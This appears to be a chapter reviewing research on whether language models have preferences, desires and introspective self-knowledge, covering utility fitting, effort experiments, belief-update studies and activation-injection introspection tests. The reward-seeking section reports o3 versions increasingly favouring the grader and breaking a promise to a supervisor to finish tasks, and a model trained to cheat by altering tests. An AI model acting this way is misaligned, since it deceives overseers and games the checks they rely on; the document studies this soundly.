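In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had either two or four ingredients. People got nothing extra for learning the recipes, but they tended to work them out gradually and then practise them in turn.

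GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B usually found a recipe that worked and kept using it. They succeeded more often than people during the game, but their scores fell sharply in a surprise test on all six recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose goals in a more human-like way and learned nearly every recipe. The researchers ran each model 50 times and found little variation between runs, while people differed a lot from one another.

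Some models kept making the same potion, which could reflect either a desire for easy success or a habit of repeating whatever had just worked. Several models also tended to pick the first potion on the list, which suggests that their choices depended partly on the layout. Researchers could test for a habit by telling a model that a potion it has mastered no longer counts as a success, much as they do in outcome devaluation experiments. If the model wants to succeed, it should switch to another potion before seeing further results.

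### Fitting preferences to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what models value from thousands of choices between two outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

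They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 for a result of 0 and about 0.84 for a result of 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights have 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the utilities can predict choices well only if those choices are fairly consistent.

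The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes the researchers checked. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

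Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that this kind of ranking of lives by country depended on how they asked. When they gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, it valued lives unequally again. In a separate survey of five models, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the replies by more than the typical difference between countries.

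GPT-4o may have chosen the neutral option because its training taught it to sound even-handed, so its answers don't prove that it was indifferent. But choosing consistently when forced to choose doesn't show that a preference matters to the chooser either. You might consistently prefer some hotel room numbers to others and still not be willing to pay a penny to change rooms.

### Whether preferences affect effort

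In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, then asked each to enter a competition by writing essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing the prize.

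| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
| --- | --- |
| Prize funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urges the model to do its best, or doesn't | 76.8% |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize funds something harmful, or there is no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when urged to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't reliably improve their writing. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. Harmful prizes did make the writing worse, which is some evidence against this explanation. But training a model to refuse harmful requests might make it put less effort into writing about anything connected with harm, whatever it believes about the sponsor.

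A model's preferences may affect how long it works on a task more than how well it does the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. If an agent also found new ways to complete the task for a favoured recipient, this would be better evidence of a desire than its answers to forced-choice questions.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they chose when choosing meant giving something up. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, and the answers depended on the wording of the question. For Claude Sonnet 4, "consciousness" was a keyword 80 times in 100 replies when they asked what it would *most* like to talk about or work on, but 25 times when they invited it to talk about anything it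 liked.

Each model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters to read and answer. The letters in one room matched the model's stated interests, and those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or disparaging remarks. After the model had read four letters, the researchers sometimes introduced prices or payments.

| Room | Price per visit, from a budget of 200 coins | Payment per visit, in other sessions |
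| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated interests | 20 | 2 |
| Coding problems | 10 | 10 |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Disparaging remarks | 2 | 20 |

Over 90 sessions, including some without coins, the models' choices generally correlated with their stated preferences, though more clearly for some models and conditions than others. This agreement is better evidence than either measure alone. But the cost was small, since 200 coins covered ten visits to the favourite room, and it is unclear why a model would want coins for anything else. A harder test would make the model give up something else it reliably chooses, as bumblebees accept heat to get better sugar.

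### Changing a belief to reveal a desire

Even behaviour that takes effort can serve several goals. A model that works hard to write good code may want to help the user, do what its developer intends, or satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. These goals usually lead to the same code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between them by changing what models believed.

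Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents didn't describe AI models following either preference, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and checked which style each copy used.

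| What drives the model | Grader rewards style A, users prefer B | Grader rewards style B, users prefer A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire for the grader's approval | A | B |
| Desire to please users | B | A |
| Habit of writing in style A | A | A |

This is the closest equivalent in AI to experiments that separate an animal's beliefs from its desires. The researchers change what the model believes would satisfy each party, then use its behaviour to infer which party it is trying to satisfy.

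The researchers had to make the two preferences conflict because, in earlier trials where they changed only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models may treat such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a prompt describing the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

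The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions generally followed the grader's preferred style more strongly. Their choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed little, so they hadn't simply become more sensitive to everyone's preferences.

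Another experiment made the model choose between finishing a task and being honest. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep its promise or break it to complete the task. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
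| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had mainly wanted to please OpenAI's leadership, it would have broken more promises in the second condition. If it had cared only about keeping its word, both figures should have been low. A simple habit is a poor explanation, because nobody had rewarded either copy for keeping or breaking this promise after its beliefs were changed. The model seems to have combined a new belief with an existing motive to do what the grader rewards.

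However, training on documents can change more than the intended belief. After this training, the early version broke fewer promises in both conditions, perhaps because the documents had made honesty more prominent. The model might also recall the grader's preferences more easily than the leadership's during a coding task. That could exaggerate the grader's influence at any one stage, but it doesn't readily explain why the influence grew. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions were just better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and concluded that this didn't explain the change.

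The experiment also doesn't show what the model wants most. It compares the grader with only a few other parties, and the model might care more about something else. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Most of the tasks were short coding problems, and the increase was weaker in some of them, so the desire may be limited to situations like those in which training produced it.

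### How far trained character carries over

Højmark and colleagues found some evidence that such a motive can spread beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by altering the tests. When the researchers reversed what the grader preferred, this model's use of one coding style shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned altering tests. In a similar comparison using another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

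Developers want good character to carry over in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits.

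Giving advice is different from acting on it, so this result suggests that training changed something more general than a particular response. The models trained on cases similar to the test may have learned only how to behave in those cases. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if some kinds of training generalize much better than others.

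Good behaviour in many settings wouldn't show why a model behaves well. A model that wanted a grader's approval might be honest everywhere because it expected graders to reward honesty. To rule this out, researchers would have to change that expectation and see whether the model stayed honest.

### One set of desires or several

Researchers could apply the contrastive method to very different tasks, such as writing code, tutoring a child and negotiating rent. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward admitting mistakes and that users would rather not hear about them. Another copy would learn the reverse. For each task, the researchers would first check that the model could recall these preferences. They would also sometimes prevent the model from admitting a mistake in its reply, so that it could do so only in a log file that both the grader and the user read.

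| Result | Best explanation |
| --- | --- |
| It follows the grader's preference in all three settings, and uses the log when necessary | One desire for the grader's approval |
| It follows the grader when coding and the child when tutoring, and uses the log in both | Separate local desires |
| It follows the grader when coding, but never uses the log | A narrow tendency from training |
| Both copies behave alike everywhere | Neither preference matters to it, or it isn't using the new beliefs |

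The second result would also fit a single desire to please whoever seems to be in charge. To test this, researchers could combine the settings, for example by having the model write a program while tutoring the child who will use it. They could vary the order of the instructions and whether the conversation began with the code or the lesson. A model with one set of desires should usually resolve conflicts between the two tasks in the same way, while a model with separate desires for each setting may resolve them according to which setting the latest message resembles.

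## What a system's reports about itself can show

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model wanted its grader's approval by training copies of it on thousands of invented documents and comparing how the copies behaved. Asking the model would have been quicker, but a language model can produce "I want to help" or "I believe you're right" whether or not it has any wants or beliefs, because its training text is full of such sentences. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the text also contains examples of people examining their own thoughts, so a model can learn to sound introspective without examining anything.

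Developers then train the model in what to say about itself. Suppose a company trains one copy of a model to answer questions about its wishes with "I'm a program and I don't want anything", and another to answer "I love solving problems". If both copies still solve the same problems in the same way, the difference between their answers reflects only the company's choice of examples, so a model's denial that it has desires is as weak as evidence as its claim to have them.

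### When a report is informative

A system's report about itself can be accurate without being informative. A model may correctly state that it is a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) just because its developers taught it to say so. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be accurate and also to depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.

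This dependence has to run through the model's internal workings, not through text it has already written. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it keeps mentioning the sea. After a few answers, the model could conclude from its own text that it was obsessed with the sea, but anyone else who read that text could conclude the same about the model.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, and he would have said something else if the reading had been normal. But he has no better access to his temperature than the experimenter does. They propose that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with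 equal or less computation. This condition is sensible because there is little point in asking a model about itself if observing it works just as well.

They applied this condition to a setting also called temperature, which controls how often the sampling program picks less likely tokens. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. But the test is awkward because the sampling program applies the temperature after the network has finished its calculation, so a model with excellent access to its own activations could still fail.

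### How well people explain themselves

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what caused their own choices. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

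Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read a description of an experiment tended to give the same explanations as those who had taken part. The participants seemed to rely on common ideas about why people do things.

The stockings study may be weaker evidence against self-reports than it appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that a shopper might move from left to right and prefer each new pair as long as it seemed at least as good as the last. Position would then affect her choice only through her comparisons, and she might describe them quite accurately.

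The evidence from split-brain patients is harder to dismiss. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene, which only his right hemisphere could see. His right hand picked a picture of a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

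His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so he made up a reason for choosing the shovel. But his right hemisphere had seen the snow and used that information to guide his hand to a sensible choice, even though his explanation didn't mention snow.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate is about 92, and the last digit is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95 because it is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

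When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. In a short account of the research, Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it internally.

Training rewarded the model for correct sums and plausible explanations, but not for explanations that matched the circuits that had produced the sums. The model would therefore probably have given the same explanation if it had used another method, and anyone who had learned addition at school could have predicted that explanation. So the circuits that add seem to be well connected to each other but poorly connected to whatever produces the explanation.

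The model may also have taken the question as a request for a method. People who ask how to get 95 usually want to hear about carrying the 1. But models also give wrong reasons when the question is clearly about their own choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples whose correct answer always came first. The models then tended to choose the first option but generally gave other reasons for their choice, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

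### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to find real self-knowledge in language models, tested whether models could predict their own behaviour better than another model could. The researchers asked models, for example, what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers trained each model on thousands of questions about its own behaviour, then trained other models on the same kind of facts about that model.

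After this training, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without training it further to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So the predictions depended partly on the model's state when it made them.

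Binder and colleagues suggest that the model begins to work out its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. That would give it information an outsider lacks about what it would say, but not about why. It would also explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

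Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for self-knowledge in 21 open models without training them to predict themselves. They measured how strongly a model favoured one sentence over another directly from the probabilities it assigned to them:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues asked language models which of two sentences was better English, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. The study found no such advantage, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25. The results were similar when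 the models were asked which of two words better continued a text.

These results are compatible with Binder's, because a model could lack an ability until someone trains it. Song and colleagues also point out that Binder's models differed from one another in many ways, which may have made each of them hard for the others to predict. But their own test also has a weakness, because asking which sentence is better English is asking about English rather than about the model. A person might rightly call a sentence ungrammatical even though it is what they would say.

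### Reporting what drives a choice

To use reports as evidence of desires, we need to know whether models can describe what moves them to choose, as well as what they would choose. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving two models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. They randomly assigned each character a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, such as ceiling height, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

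total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of a feature and x is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and that two flats are otherwise equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area gets 72 − 20 = 52 points. One that scores 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he buys the first.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights behind those choices. They then worked out from new choices how heavily the models weighed each feature, and asked them to report those weights in separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

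| Model | Before learning the preferences | After learning them | After training on accurate reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For the final column, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved the models' reports about characters whose preferences they had never learned, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, so the trained models come close to the best human result.

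This is the best evidence so far that a model can report something that also guides its choices. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. A model that learned from examples to choose high ceilings may also have learned to report that high ceilings matter, and it could give that report without consulting anything inside itself.

Training can also make reports less trustworthy. Plunkett and colleagues mention the widespread worry that training a model directly on its written reasoning could encourage deception.

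### Planting a thought

Lindsey tested more directly whether changing a model's inner state changes its report. To get a pattern of activations for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that a researcher might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

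The yes-or-no question matters because the model has to detect that something is unusual to answer "yes" before naming the word. If asked only what it was thinking about, it could say "I'm thinking about bread" just because the planted pattern made "bread" more likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the strength that worked best and planted the concept about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Planting concepts during unrelated questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often, so the planting wasn't just making it agreeable. Opus 4.1 also described some of the planted thoughts vividly, for example as overly intense, but Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up.

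In another experiment, Lindsey tested reports of intention by inserting "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asking the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The model hadn't chosen the word in either case, so like the split-brain patient, it was explaining something that had started elsewhere.

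### Detecting something without knowing what

Later experiments suggest that detecting a planted concept and naming it are largely separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open models. Excluding garbled replies, Qwen3 235B detected that something had been planted 53.9% of the time at the best layer and Llama 3.1 405B did so 31.7% of the time, with no false alarms in 80 trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

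Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, which suggests that the planted pattern gradually pushed the model towards the right word as it wrote. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the model detects that something is odd and then makes up what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

Even tests of whether the models notice something need careful controls. In one of the settings that worked well, Qwen also reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts of its own more often than it gave either of these answers, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect.

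*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of how Gemma 3 27B detects a planted thought. Early features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the planted concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. Before its assistant training, the model couldn't detect planted thoughts. It reported a thought 42.3% of the time when nobody had planted one, about as often as when somebody had.

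The model's later training seems to have enabled it to detect internal disturbances, but also to have made it deny them. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that leads the model to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. So when a model denies having a thought, its circuits may still have registered a disturbance that its training led it to deny. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found, with a smaller Qwen model, that the wording of the question can also matter a great deal.

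Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported a planted thought on these trials too. When the models could choose between a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that someone has altered their activations.

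Not knowing where a state came from doesn't rule out introspection. You can know that you have a tune in your head without knowing whether you heard it on the radio or just thought of it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin, but they point out that a program could print a warning whenever its activity passed a certain level. The warning could be accurate and depend on the program's inner state, even though the program wouldn't represent that state as its own.

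### Animals that decline hard choices

Researchers who study animals met this difficulty much earlier. In 2001, Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and then, after a delay, let them either take a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food pellet. On some trials, the monkeys had to take the test, and they did worse on those than when they had chosen to take it. They also declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture, so they seemed to know when they had forgotten.

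In 2013, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron trained honeybees to choose according to whether a shape was above or below a line, giving them sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The bees could also leave without choosing, and they did so more often when the choice was hard.

Carruthers argued in 2008 that animals can decline tests they are likely to fail without knowing anything about their own minds. Suppose a peanut for passing the test is worth 1 to a monkey, and a pellet for declining it is worth 0.6. If the monkey is 90% confident that it saw a particular picture, the test is worth 0.9 and it should take it. If it is only 40% confident, the test is worth 0.4 and it should choose the pellet. The monkey needs some degree of confidence about the picture, but it doesn't need a thought about its memory. A bee could manage with even less, because the hardest shapes look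 much like both shapes that have led to sugar and shapes that have led to quinine, so they may attract and repel her about equally.

Even if Carruthers is right, the monkey has something like a belief. It combines uncertain information about a picture with the values of two foods, and that ability is much closer to what belief requires than an ability to describe its uncertainty would be.

### From a report to a belief

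A false report therefore doesn't show that a system has no belief. The fault may lie in whatever produces the report. If a robot always fetches a parcel from the north warehouse and keeps visitors there away from it, the robot may well have a belief about where the parcel is, even if its reports about its own reasoning are nonsense.

A true report is evidence of integration only if the state it describes also guides what the system does. When Opus 4.1 correctly reports a planted thought about bread, information has passed from one part of the network to another, but the model needn't have any beliefs or desires about bread.

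The models that reported Macbeth's preferences come closest to meeting this condition, since they described weights they also used to choose flats. But training might have produced one state that makes them choose high ceilings and another that makes them say ceilings matter. To find out, researchers could alter the activations behind the choices until the models chose low ceilings, and then ask them how much ceiling height matters. If the models still reported a preference for high ceilings, their earlier reports would have been accurate only because the same training examples had shaped two separate states.
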